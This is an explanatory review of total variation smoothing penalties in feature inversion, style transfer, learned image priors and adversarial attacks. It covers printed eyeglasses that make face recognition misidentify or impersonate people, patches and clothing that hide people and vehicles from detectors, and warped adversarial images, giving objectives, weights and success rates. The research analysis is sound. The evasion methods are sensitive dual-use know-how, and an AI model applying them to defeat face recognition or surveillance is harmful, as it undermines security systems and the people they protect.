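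In the 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi support this judgment with a small experiment on people. They put the constant on the code term instead, so their "strong", "weak" and "no" smoothing correspond to weights of 1, 0.01 and 0. (The scaling also changed, so these numbers are not comparable with 0.5, 5 and 50.) Thirteen people unfamiliar with this research saw pairs of reconstructions from the same photograph and layer, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. The pairs came from 25 photographs and four layers. People preferred some smoothing to none at every layer, and clearly preferred strong smoothing for the deepest layers. The experiment shows that the penalty makes inversions easier to interpret, but it did not test whether people would mistake them for ordinary photographs.

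Mahendran and Vedaldi also ran an automatic check, which agreed only partly with people's preferences. It measured how closely the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels in each reconstruction matched their typical distribution in photographs. Light smoothing gave the best match for early layers and heavier smoothing for middle ones. In the deepest layers, where people clearly preferred strong smoothing, the smoothing weight made little difference to the match.

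### Adversarial noise as high-frequency structure

Successful inversion seemed to conflict with the discovery of adversarial examples. If a network's code contains enough information to recover a recognisable picture, it is odd that an imperceptible perturbation can change the network's answer. Tatu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in SIFT, another hand-designed code, by showing that the right added noise could give any two images nearly the same code.

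Mahendran and Vedaldi answer that both kinds of attack rely on high-frequency structure (rapid changes from one pixel to the next) of a kind that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. An inversion with a smoothness penalty avoids images with this structure. In 2014 they wrote that this "easily" resolves the conflict, but in 2016 they wrote only that it may.

One of their results supports the explanation. When they greatly lowered the weight, the optimiser still matched the codes very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural. The network therefore responds to some noise-like images almost exactly as it does to photographs. However, they did not measure the frequencies in adversarial perturbations or test whether a TV penalty prevents attacks. The smooth adversarial patches described earlier also fool models, so high-frequency noise is not necessary for an attack.

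*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also associates a network's sensitivity to adversarial examples with the high-frequency patterns that appear in images optimised without a penalty.

### Image transformation networks

In the first neural method for style transfer, Gatys and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the image had the content of a photograph and the style of a painting. Like inversion, this required a new optimisation for every image. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, trained an image transformation network to do the same job in a single pass.

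The full loss for an output image $\hat y$, a photograph $y_c$ and a painting $y_s$ is

$$\lambda_c\,\ell_{\text{feat}}(\hat y,y_c)+\lambda_s\,\ell_{\text{style}}(\hat y,y_s)+\lambda_{TV}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat y)$$

A second network, already trained to classify images and kept fixed, supplies the first two terms. The content term is the squared distance between the output's code and the photograph's code at one layer, divided by the number of values in the code. It is almost the same as the first term in feature inversion.

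The style term compares which features occur together. Each layer has a set of channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern at every position in the image. If $\phi_{h,w,c}$ is the response of channel $c$ at position $(h,w)$, and the layer has $C$ channels of $H$ by $W$ positions, the Gram matrix is

$$G_{c,c'}=\frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{h,w}\phi_{h,w,c}\,\phi_{h,w,c'}$$

An entry is large when two patterns, such as blue areas and curved strokes, tend to appear in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix does not record where they appear. The style term adds up the squared differences between the output's matrices and the painting's over four layers.

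Gatys and colleagues changed the pixels of $\hat y$ directly. In the version by Johnson and colleagues, $\hat y=f_W(x)$ is the output of the transformation network for a photograph $x$, and training changes the network's internal parameters $W$ to reduce the average loss over many photographs:

$$\min_W\;\text{average over } x \text{ of}\;\Big[\lambda_c\,\ell_{\text{feat}}(f_W(x),x)+\lambda_s\,\ell_{\text{style}}(f_W(x),y_s)+\lambda_{TV}\,\mathrm{TV}(f_W(x))\Big]$$

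If the network leaves a bright speck in its output, the gradient of the TV term at that pixel passes back through the network and changes the parameters that produced the speck. After training, the user needs neither the loss nor the classifier to make an image, so the smoothing adds no computation.

Johnson and colleagues trained one network for each painting, on about 80,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Training took roughly four hours on one graphics card. The finished network processed an image of that size in 0.015 seconds, while 500 steps of direct optimisation took 15.86 seconds, about a thousand times as long. The network was somewhat less accurate than the full optimisation. On 50 photographs, with a Picasso as the style, its loss was about the same as that of direct optimisation after 50 to 100 steps.

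Johnson and colleagues used TV weights between one millionth and one ten-thousandth, choosing one for each style by cross-validation (comparing settings on images held back from training). A single weight would probably not suit every style, because a painting with fine brushwork needs rougher output than one with flat areas of colour.

The penalty may not be negligible, even with such small weights. The paper does not give its formula for total variation, so this estimate assumes a plain sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 391,680 pairs of neighbouring values. If they differ by 5 on average, the sum is about 2 million, and the penalty is about 2 at the smallest weight and 200 at the largest.

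Building the penalty into a network's training has two drawbacks. Changing the penalty's weight means retraining the network, whereas a method that optimises each image separately only has to be rerun. Training also lowers roughness only on average over the training photographs, so the network can still produce a rough output from an unusual photograph. Networks trained to produce adversarial examples have the same drawbacks.

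Total variation's contribution to style transfer is also uncertain. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that style transfer needs no separate image prior, because the style term already copies fine detail from a real picture. Johnson and colleagues used the same penalty weights for their networks and for the direct optimisation they compared them with, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

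### Comparison with other image priors

The deep image prior replaces the penalty with the structure of a network. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, take an untrained image-generating network with random parameters $\theta$, feed it a fixed block of random numbers $z$, and adjust the parameters until the output $f_\theta(z)$ fits the data:

$$\min_\theta\;E(f_\theta(z))$$

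In feature inversion, $E$ is the distance between codes, and the objective has no roughness term. With about two million adjustable parameters, the network can eventually reproduce almost any image, including pure noise, but gradient descent reaches natural-looking images in far fewer steps. Stopping early therefore keeps most of the noise out. In one test on a damaged picture, the output was clean after 2,400 steps but had reproduced the damage by 50,000.

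When Ulyanov and colleagues inverted the layers of AlexNet, they got much clearer images than the TV penalty produced, especially for two deep layers where the penalty still left noise. They compare the images only visually, without scores. The comparison is also weaker evidence about total variation than it seems, because the TV results come from Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 method, which uses the squared penalty by default.

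Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021) compared three priors quantitatively in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*. They altered photographs of unsmiling faces until a classifier labelled them as smiling. Unlike an attacker, they wanted a meaningful change, which should appear mainly around the mouth and cheeks. The priors were true total variation together with a limit on pixel values, the deep image prior, and an implicit neural representation, which is a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its coordinates.

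Across 5,000 faces, the region containing the changes averaged 0.43 of the image with total variation, 0.29 with the deep image prior and 0.28 with the implicit representation. Thiagarajan and colleagues also trained a new classifier with the altered faces as its examples of smiling, and tested it on real faces. It was less accurate than the original classifier by 31 percentage points when the faces were made with total variation, 23 with the deep image prior and 26 with the implicit representation. None of the priors by itself produced a visible smile. Adding a term that kept the images close to the training data cut the loss of accuracy with the implicit representation from 26 points to 8, a bigger gain than any change of prior.

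Another alternative is to learn the penalty from photographs. Many learned penalties extend total variation. A design called fields of experts, introduced in the 2000s, replaces the horizontal and vertical differences with many small filters and the absolute value with other functions:

$$R(x)=\sum_j\sum_p \psi_j\big((W_jx)_p\big)$$

Here $W_j$ is a filter, $p$ is a position in the image and $\psi_j$ is the function applied to the filter's output. Training sets the filters and the functions. *Total Deep Variation for Linear Inverse Problems* (Kobler, Kunisch and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sum with a deep network of about 427,000 parameters, trained on 400 photographs.

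In *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems*, Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested many such penalties under the same conditions. The tasks included removing noise from 68 photographs and reconstructing medical X-ray (CT) scans from few angles. The scores are signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where an increase of 3 decibels halves the squared error.

| Penalty | Photographs | CT scans |
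|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 27.30 | 30.99 |
| Learned filters, convex (about 15,000 parameters) | 28.01 | 32.30 |
| Total deep variation (about 400,000) | 29.24 | 33.67 |
| Least-squares residual network (about 4 million) | 29.27 | 33.72 |

The best learned penalty has roughly 36% less squared error than total variation on photographs and 47% less on scans. Penalties trained only on ordinary photographs also mostly did better than total variation on the scans. But the gain depends on the training method. With one method, the largest network scored 27.09 on photographs, lower than total variation did.

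Learned penalties can also add false detail. Hertrich and colleagues found that, on a picture of a castle, the two best-scoring penalties produced convincing windows that differed from the real ones. Total variation loses detail but has no stored examples to draw new detail from. This matters in feature inversion, where the purpose is to see what a code contains. Ulyanov and colleagues call the TV norm a weak but relatively unbiased prior. A network trained to invert codes gives smoother pictures, but some of what they show may come from its training images. Like total variation, the deep image prior avoids this problem, but it takes several minutes of computing per image.

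### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use total variation for feature visualisation, which is closely related to inversion. The goal is to find an image that makes one part of a network respond as strongly as possible, rather than one that matches a whole code. Researchers now usually combine the penalty with other ways of suppressing noise.

*SALVE* (2025) uses the TV penalty in much the original way, to visualise the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a code into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Its objective combines the feature's strength with the TV penalty and a limit on pixel values, and it randomly transforms the image at every step. *VITAL* (2025) keeps the TV penalty as one of its auxiliary terms, to remove leftover noise and small flaws.

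Other work controls an image's frequencies directly by writing the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and optimising the waves instead of the pixels. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) does this to suppress high-frequency noise. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) combines it with a "total variation" penalty of weight 0.01, which is again a sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, including diagonal neighbours.

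Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied the penalty to the image generator Stable Diffusion. This model works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into the final picture. The compressed version is a grid that roughly preserves positions, so total variation can measure its roughness too. They tried weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 and judged the pictures by eye. A weight of 0.5 helped for single channels of the network, which often respond to several unrelated things. For sparse autoencoder features, smoothing made the results worse, so they set the weight to 0. Both cases required a recognisable starting image. Without one, the optimisation produced high-frequency noise on every channel they tested.

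## Total variation in printed attacks: eyeglasses and patches

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a smoothness penalty to make inverted images easier to recognise. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues applied it to patterns that a printer has to reproduce and a camera has to record. They printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks mistake the wearer for someone else. Makers of adversarial patches then adopted the penalty, usually with a second one that keeps the colours printable. Both penalties are still common in attacks from 2025 and 2026.

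### The eyeglasses attack

An attacker facing a real camera controls only their own appearance, and heavy make-up or a mask would attract attention. Sharif and colleagues chose eyeglasses because people wear them anyway. The frames cover about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel face image. The researchers printed the front of the frames on glossy paper with an inkjet printer, for about $0.22, and attached the printout to a real pair of glasses.

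They tried untargeted white-box attacks, which they call "dodging", and targeted ones, which they call "impersonation". A pattern fitted to a single photograph may fail on the next one, because the wearer's pose and expression change, so the optimiser works on a whole set $X$ of photographs of the attacker. To impersonate a target $t$, it looks for the perturbation $r$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f(x+r),t\big)+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(r)+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

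$f$ is the network, and $\ell$ falls as the network's confidence that the face belongs to $t$ rises. For dodging, the optimiser instead maximises the loss for the wearer's real identity. NPS is the non-printability score, explained below. The TV term uses the square-root formula, so it is true total variation rather than the squared version Mahendran and Vedaldi mostly used.

The frames start as a solid colour, such as yellow. At every step of gradient descent, the program shifts them at random by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern still works if the glasses slip a little.

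Sharif and colleagues set $\kappa_1$ to 0.15 and $\kappa_2$ to 0.25. They found that these weights worked but did not explore others widely, because each attack took a long time to compute. With about 30 photographs, one step took 53 seconds on a laptop, and the full 300 steps took about 4.4 hours.

### Two reasons for smoothness

One reason for the TV penalty is to make the attack plausibly deniable. Photographs consist largely of smooth areas in which colours change gradually, so a smooth pattern should look more natural. If nobody notices anything odd about the glasses, the wearer can blame the misidentification on a software error. The other reason is that sampling noise makes a camera unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, so a pattern that depends on them may stop working.

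A pattern can meet one of these requirements without the other. A camera would capture large blocks of neon colour clearly, but they would look strange on a pair of glasses. A fine wood grain would look ordinary but might blur in the photo.

Sharif and colleagues support the camera argument with two measurements. When they let the optimiser change the whole face digitally, the attack always succeeded, and the mean change per pixel was only 1.7. When they printed a perturbation and scanned it, the mean error per pixel was 22.9, more than 13 times as large. (They do not state the scale, but errors this large are possible only if brightness runs from 0 to 255.) Printing would therefore obscure the perturbation, even if someone could apply it to a face.

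These figures show that faint changes are lost in printing. They are weaker evidence for smoothness, because the error includes wrong colours as well as lost detail, and a TV penalty does not strengthen faint changes. The better argument for smoothness is that cameras average out fine detail. If each camera pixel covers a 2 by 2 block of a black-and-white checkerboard, the camera records uniform grey, but an image that is black on the left and white on the right stays intact. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mixing of colours when a camera moves further away or a program shrinks an image.

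Random errors also average out over flat areas. The printing error had a standard deviation of about 38. If the errors in different pixels were independent, the average error over a flat area of 10 by 10 pixels would have a standard deviation of only about 3.8. But if a printer makes every red too dark, the whole area shifts in the same direction, and smoothing doesn't correct that.

Sharif and colleagues did not test either reason directly. They do not report printing any glasses made without the TV penalty, and they did not ask anyone whether the glasses looked suspicious. They acknowledge that inconspicuousness is subjective and that measuring it properly would require studies with people.

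### The non-printability score

Printers can reproduce only some of the colours that a file can contain. To find out which, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of all colours and photographed it. The photograph contained more than 10,000 distinct colours, which they reduced to 30 representative ones. If $P$ is this set, the non-printability score of a pixel $p$ is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(p)=\prod_{c\in P}|p-c|$$

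where $|p-c|$ is the distance between two colours. If the pixel matches any printable colour, one factor is zero and so is the product. The score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels.

The non-printability score and total variation measure unrelated properties. Shuffling the pixels of a pattern leaves its non-printability score unchanged but usually changes its total variation. A patch in a single unprintable colour has zero total variation but a high non-printability score.

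A printer may reproduce even printable colours inaccurately. Sharif and colleagues recorded the printed colour that each requested colour produced, then replaced each pixel's colour with the one whose printed result was closest to the intended colour.

### Results with the printed glasses

In digital tests, patterns confined to the eyeglass frames were almost as effective as changes to the whole face. Dodging always succeeded. Impersonation succeeded every time against two networks trained to recognize 10 and 143 people, and in about 92% of attempts against one trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities.

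For the physical tests, three of the paper's authors wore the glasses and tried to fool the two smaller networks, which had been trained to recognise their faces. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while changing their pose slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

Dodging worked in at least 97% of the photographs in five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth, the network recognised the wearer in every photograph. He was the only one of the network's ten subjects who wore glasses in the training pictures, so Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, raised his success rate to 80% but were more conspicuous.

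Impersonation was less reliable:

| People the network knew | Target | Success rate | Success rate with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | One of the other wearers | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, an attack succeeds only if the network's confidence in the target exceeds a threshold that an operator might set to keep strangers out (0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger). The attempt to pass as Clive Owen mostly failed, even with the larger frames. A 16% success rate could still be enough to unlock a device that allows unlimited attempts and has no such threshold.

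All of these glasses were optimized with the full objective, including both penalties. The results show that smooth, printable patterns can fool a network through a camera, but they don't show how much the TV penalty contributed.

### From eyeglasses to person detectors

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied both penalties to a patch that hides people from an object detector. The patch is a printed board about 40 cm wide, which a person holds in front of their body. For a patch $P$, the objective is

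$$L=L_{\text{obj}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{NPS}(P)+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

The attack term $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image. Objectness is the detector's estimate of the probability that a box contains any object. This three-part sum became the standard objective for printed patches, though later work often changes the attack term or drops a penalty.

To train the patch, Thys and colleagues first ran the detector, YOLOv2, on photographs of pedestrians to get a box around each person. The program then rotated the current patch by up to 20 degrees, changed its size, brightness, contrast and noise at random, and pasted it onto each person at the same place relative to the box. It ran the detector again, and the optimiser adjusted the patch's pixels, which had started as random noise, to lower the objective. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation because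 it optimises the average result over many random changes.

The finished patch cut the detector's recall on test photographs from 100% to 26%, while a patch of random noise cut it only to 87%. The starting figure is 100% because the detector's own boxes served as the correct answers. Minimising the probability of the label "person" instead of the objectness score cut recall only to 78%. Minimising the product of the two cut it to 39%, and one of the patches made this way resembled a teddy bear, which is how the detector labelled it.

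Average precision fell similarly. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists a drop from 100% to 25.5%, and Bagley and colleagues measured 25.0% when they tested the patch themselves. The physical evidence is weaker. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked "quite well" when held in the right position, but they gave no success rate.

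Deniability matters less for a patch like this, since a person holding a patterned board in front of their body is conspicuous anyway. Thys and colleagues say they include the TV penalty to favour smooth colour transitions and prevent noisy images.

They also changed the non-printability score to use only a pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour, rather than the product of its distances to all of them. Suppose a pixel is 0.1 from the nearest of 30 printable colours and 0.6 from each of the others. The nearest-colour score is 0.1, while the product is about 0.00000004, so the two formulas need very different weights.

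It is unclear whether the non-printability score affects attack strength. Bagley and colleagues trained a patch by the same method without the score, and the detector's average precision was 44.6%, against 25.0% for the original patch. Removing the score seems to have weakened the attack, but the gap may have another cause, because the comparison used single patches from separate training runs and the test was digital, where printability cannot matter. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* treats the score mainly as a constraint on printing, not as a way to strengthen the attack.

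### Patches in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still justify the TV penalty on grounds of appearance, printing or both. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025), which uses the same three-part objective on overhead images of ships, says that avoiding abrupt changes makes the patch look more natural.

Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, want smooth patches because they look more realistic and because printers and cameras do not reproduce a digital pattern exactly. They attacked the kind of camera system that identifies products in unstaffed shops. On a mock shop shelf, their printed patches hid snacks in 69% of video frames and fruit in 78%. Patches made the detector report a product that was not there in 24% and 45% of frames, and mistake one product for another in only about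 10%.

In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) aim for a printable patch with little visual noise. They print patches on foam boards 1.2 metres wide and lay them on car roofs to hide the cars from drones that carry both ordinary and infrared cameras. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than light ones, so a printed pattern also produces a pattern of heat. A small network predicts how each colour will appear in infrared, which lets the optimiser attack both cameras with one patch. The objective includes a TV penalty but no non-printability score. In digital tests against a YOLOv5 detector, this patch hid 67% of vehicles in one collection of drone images, while the 2019 patch hid 30%.

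Bagley and colleagues also leave out the non-printability score, because they show their patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures. They keep the TV penalty and add a method that groups pixels into larger areas of uniform colour.

Other attackers have moved from boards to clothing. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes a pattern that can repeat in all directions, which was printed many times on cloth and sewn into clothes. During training, the program also bends the pattern to imitate folds. Repetition creates visible seams between the copies. *AdvSerial* applies a TV penalty to its clothing pattern, but small differences between pixels can still cause large changes in a detector's response, so it also routes the seams through areas to which the detector is insensitive.

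Even with both penalties, a printed patch works only from some camera positions. Yuan and Zhang, whose default objective includes both, checked their computer models against photographs of printed patches on signs, books and other objects. When the camera was within 15 degrees of head-on, the patches succeeded in 63% of photographs taken from less than a metre away and 25% of those taken from three metres or more. At less than a metre but more than 45 degrees to the side, they almost never succeeded. The eyeglasses were tested under much easier conditions, at one distance and in steady lighting.

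### Why weights cannot be compared between papers

The weights in these papers differ widely:

| Attack | TV formula as printed | TV weight | Attack term and its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | Sum | 0.15 | Sum of losses over 30 to 50 photographs, 1 |
| Bagley and colleagues | Sum | 2.5 | Highest objectness score, 1 |
| Long and colleagues | Sum | 2.5 | Average detection score, 1 |
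| Na and colleagues | Mean | 1.0 or 0.5 | Detection loss, 3 |
| *AdvSerial* | Not given | 0.1 | Two terms, 0.5 each |

Bagley and colleagues attribute the value of 2.5 to Thys and colleagues, whose paper gives no number and describes the weights only as "determined empirically".

The TV weights can't be compared directly across papers, so they don't show that the recent patches are smoothed more than ten times as strongly as the eyeglasses. Only the ratio between an objective's weights matters, because doubling every term does not change which image is best. Na and colleagues' weights of 1 and 3, for example, are equivalent to 0.33 and 1. The attack terms also differ. Sharif and colleagues add up the loss over all their photographs, so using twice as many would roughly halve the relative effect of the same TV weight.

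The largest discrepancy comes from whether total variation is summed or averaged over the pixels. In a patch of 300 by 300 pixels (90,000 in total), a contribution of 0.05 per pixel gives a sum of 4,500 and a mean of 0.05. A weight of 2.5 on the mean therefore has the same effect as a weight of about 0.000028 on the sum.

The printed formula does not always show whether a program uses the sum or the mean. Bagley and colleagues and Long and colleagues both print a sum with a weight of 2.5, but this combination can hardly have produced their patches. The attack term is a probability or an average of detection scores, so it cannot exceed 1. A blank patch has no total variation, so its objective is at most 1. With a weight of 2.5 on the sum, any patch with a total variation above 0.4 would do worse than a blank one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single speck differing from its surroundings by 0.12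 already exceeds that limit, so the optimiser would produce an almost uniform patch. The weight makes sense if the program divides the sum by the number of pixels. A patch with a mean total variation of 0.05 would then have a penalty of 0.125, which is plausible next to a score between 0 and 1.

The total variation function in Kornia, an image-processing library, adds to the confusion because it returns either a sum or a mean, depending on a setting. It also returns a separate value for each colour, so adding the three values gives a result three times as large as averaging them.

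The right weight also depends on the range of pixel values. The same image has 255 times as much total variation on a scale from 0 to 255 as on a scale from 0 to 1, so the weight has to be 255 times smaller to compensate.

Patch size changes the total variation even when two programs use the same formula. Take a white square that fills the middle third of a black patch in each direction. On a patch 300 pixels wide, the square has a perimeter of 400 pixels. Total variation is perimeter times contrast, so the sum is 400 and the mean is 0.0044. On a patch 60 pixels wide, close to the 64 that Na and colleagues use, the same design has a sum of 80, which is five times smaller, and a mean of 0.022, which is five times larger. The mean for random static, however, stays about the same at any size, so no single factor can convert a weight from one patch size to another.

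Some programs use the name total variation for a sum or mean of squared differences. One modified copy of torchmetrics, a library from Lightning AI, squares the differences in its "TV Loss". Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 makes the squared result 65,025 times as large, compared with 255 times for unsquared differences. On the 0–1 scale, squaring leaves a jump from black to white at 1 but shrinks a difference of 0.05 to 0.0025, a twentieth of its size. The right conversion between the squared and unsquared versions therefore depends on how much of a picture's roughness comes from strong edges and how much from faint noise.

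## Total variation on pixel displacements: warped adversarial examples

The TV penalty on a printed patch compares the colours of neighbouring pixels. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) describes a digital, white-box attack that moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The attack bends an image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber, and its TV penalty compares the displacements of neighbouring pixels.

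Warping was chosen because the usual limits on perturbation size are a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values a lot, especially along edges, but the photograph looks the same.

### Flow fields and interpolation

A flow field gives every pixel of the adversarial image a displacement $(\Delta u,\Delta v)$. To colour the pixel in column $u_0$ and row $v_0$, the program reads the original image at

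$$(u,v)=(u_0+\Delta u,\;v_0+\Delta v)$$

The displacements point from the new image back to the old one, because pushing old pixels forward would leave holes in the new image wherever no pixel landed (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

Displacements are usually fractions of a pixel, so the program has to read between pixels. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, giving nearer ones more weight:

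$$x_{\text{adv}}(u_0,v_0)=\sum_{q}x_q\,(1-|u-u_q|)(1-|v-v_q|)$$

Suppose a black pixel (0) has a white neighbour (1) on its right. A displacement of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives a new value of $0.75\times0+0.25\times1=0.25$. A slightly longer displacement gives a slightly lighter grey, so an optimiser can use the formula's slope to adjust the displacement.

Each pixel in the warped image is an average of four original pixels, so it cannot be brighter or darker than all four. A blank wall stays blank however much the program warps it. Displacements have the most effect at edges, where Xiao and colleagues found the largest ones. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow was on the bike, whichever wrong label they aimed for.

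### The objective

The optimiser looks for the flow field $f$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f)+\lambda L_{\text{flow}}(f)$$

The first term comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, an earlier method that searches for the smallest change in pixel values that produces a chosen wrong label. If $g_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$ and $t$ is the target label,

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}g_i(x_{\text{adv}})-g_t(x_{\text{adv}}),\;0\Big)$$

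If the target scores 3 and the best other label scores 5, the loss is 2. The loss reaches zero when the two scores are equal and stays there if the target's score rises further. Beyond that point, making the network more confident in the target doesn't lower the loss, so the optimiser can only make the flow smoother.

The second term is the TV penalty, which adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels $p$ and $q$:

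$$L_{\text{flow}}(f)=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\text{ next to }p}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

The square root here combines the two components of one difference, whereas in the square-root formula for pixel colours it combines a pixel's differences from two neighbours.

The table gives the penalty for three flows on a 4 by 4 image, counting each pair of neighbours once. In all three flows, every pixel's displacement is exactly one pixel long.

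| Flow | Penalty |
|---|---|
| All displacements point right | 0 |
| The left half points left and the right half points right | 8 |
| Left and right alternate in a checkerboard | 48 |

In the first flow, all the displacements are equal, so the penalty for moving the whole image is zero. In the checkerboard, the two pixels in each of the 24 neighbouring pairs move in opposite directions, and their displacements differ by 2.

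The penalty is a less reliable guide to how noticeable other movements are. Rotating an image by one degree is hard to notice, but it makes every pair of neighbours differ by about 0.017 pixels. A 32 by 32 image has 1,984 such pairs, so the penalty is about 35. Tearing the same image down the middle by moving one half by a pixel gives a penalty of only 32, and moving a 3 by 3 block by a pixel gives 12. Total variation on displacements allows sudden tears, just as total variation on colours allows sharp edges, and it penalises small local movements only lightly.

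An obvious change can also have a low score. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a small ball flying quickly across an otherwise static scene. The flow between two frames has low total variation, but people easily see that the ball has moved.

### Success against ordinary networks

Xiao and colleagues set the weight to 0.05 and used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent slopes. They attacked networks that classify CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories. The targeted attack succeeded 99.56% of the time against ResNet32, a network with about 0.5 million parameters, and 98.84% of the time against a wide ResNet34 with 46 million. It succeeded at least 99.95% of the time against three networks that read handwritten digits.

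The displacements had a root-mean-square length of 0.0028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.052 for the digits, but the paper gives no unit. The unit is probably not pixels, since a shift of 0.0028 pixels would change even a black-to-white edge by less than one brightness level out of 255. If the unit is the image width, the typical displacement is about 0.09 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 pixels for the digits. The attack would then visibly bend the digits, but on photographs it would be close to ordinary recolouring, in which each pixel takes on a little of its neighbour's colour.

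### Success against defended networks

Adversarial training, the standard defence, includes adversarial examples in a network's training. Xiao and colleagues tested three versions. The first uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the network's error. The second uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller steps of this kind. The third, ensemble training, takes its examples from attacks on other networks.

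| Network | Training | Carlini-Wagner success | Warp success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | FGSM | 11.9% | 43.36% |
| ResNet32 | Ensemble | 10.3% | 36.89% |
| ResNet32 | PGD | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| Wide ResNet34 | FGSM | 7.61% | 31.66% |
| Wide ResNet34 | Ensemble | 8.43% | 29.56% |
| Wide ResNet34 | PGD | 13.90% | 31.6% |

The warp succeeded two to four times as often as the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the two attacks had different limits. The Carlini-Wagner attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, while the warp had only the TV penalty, which does not cap the displacements or the resulting changes in colour. The defended networks had also been trained on changes of up to 8 levels, but not on warps. Xiao and colleagues point out that a limit on pixel values makes no sense for warps, since a one-pixel shift would exceed it. A fairer comparison would match the attacks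 by how often people notice them, but Xiao and colleagues did not do this.

The results show that adversarial training protects less well against a kind of change it did not include, but not that warps are stronger in general. PGD training still halved the warp's success rate against ResNet32, from 99.56% to 49.19%.

The paper's description also suggests that its examples were made against the ordinary networks and then tested on the defended ones. If so, the Carlini-Wagner figures understate what a direct attack could do. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a result in which a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept only 47% accuracy under a direct attack with the same limit on pixel changes.

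Later tests give a different ranking. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, wrote their own version of the warp and tested it and the Carlini-Wagner attack on a PGD-trained ResNet50. The warp fooled the network 27% of the time, compared with 68% for Carlini-Wagner. The warp also did worse than Carlini-Wagner against the other two kinds of adversarial training.

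Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found that training on pixel changes gives considerable protection against warps. PGD training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a flow-based attack from 9.34% to 72.29%, averaged over several attack strengths. Training on warps, rotations and similar changes raised it to 83.63%. But their attack took at most 15 steps and capped the size of the displacements instead of penalising their total variation, so it may have been weaker than the original flow-based attack.

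Blurring was a less effective defence against warps than against pixel noise. After Xiao and colleagues replaced each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, the two CIFAR-10 networks classified 45% and 50% of the warped images correctly. The same filter restores accuracy to about 70% for FGSM examples and 80% for Carlini-Wagner ones. This fits the idea that smooth changes survive blurring, but Xiao and colleagues did not test an unsmoothed warp. When they included the filter in the attack, the attack again succeeded almost every time.

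### Whether people notice the warp

Xiao and colleagues recruited 93 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test how realistic the warped images looked. Participants saw a photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each person judged at most 50 pairs. Across 600 images and 2,740 judgements, people chose the warped version 47.01% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference.

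The shortfall of three percentage points is small but probably not due to chance, since it is about three standard errors if the judgements were independent. People would produce the same result if they spotted the warp in 6% of trials and guessed in the rest.

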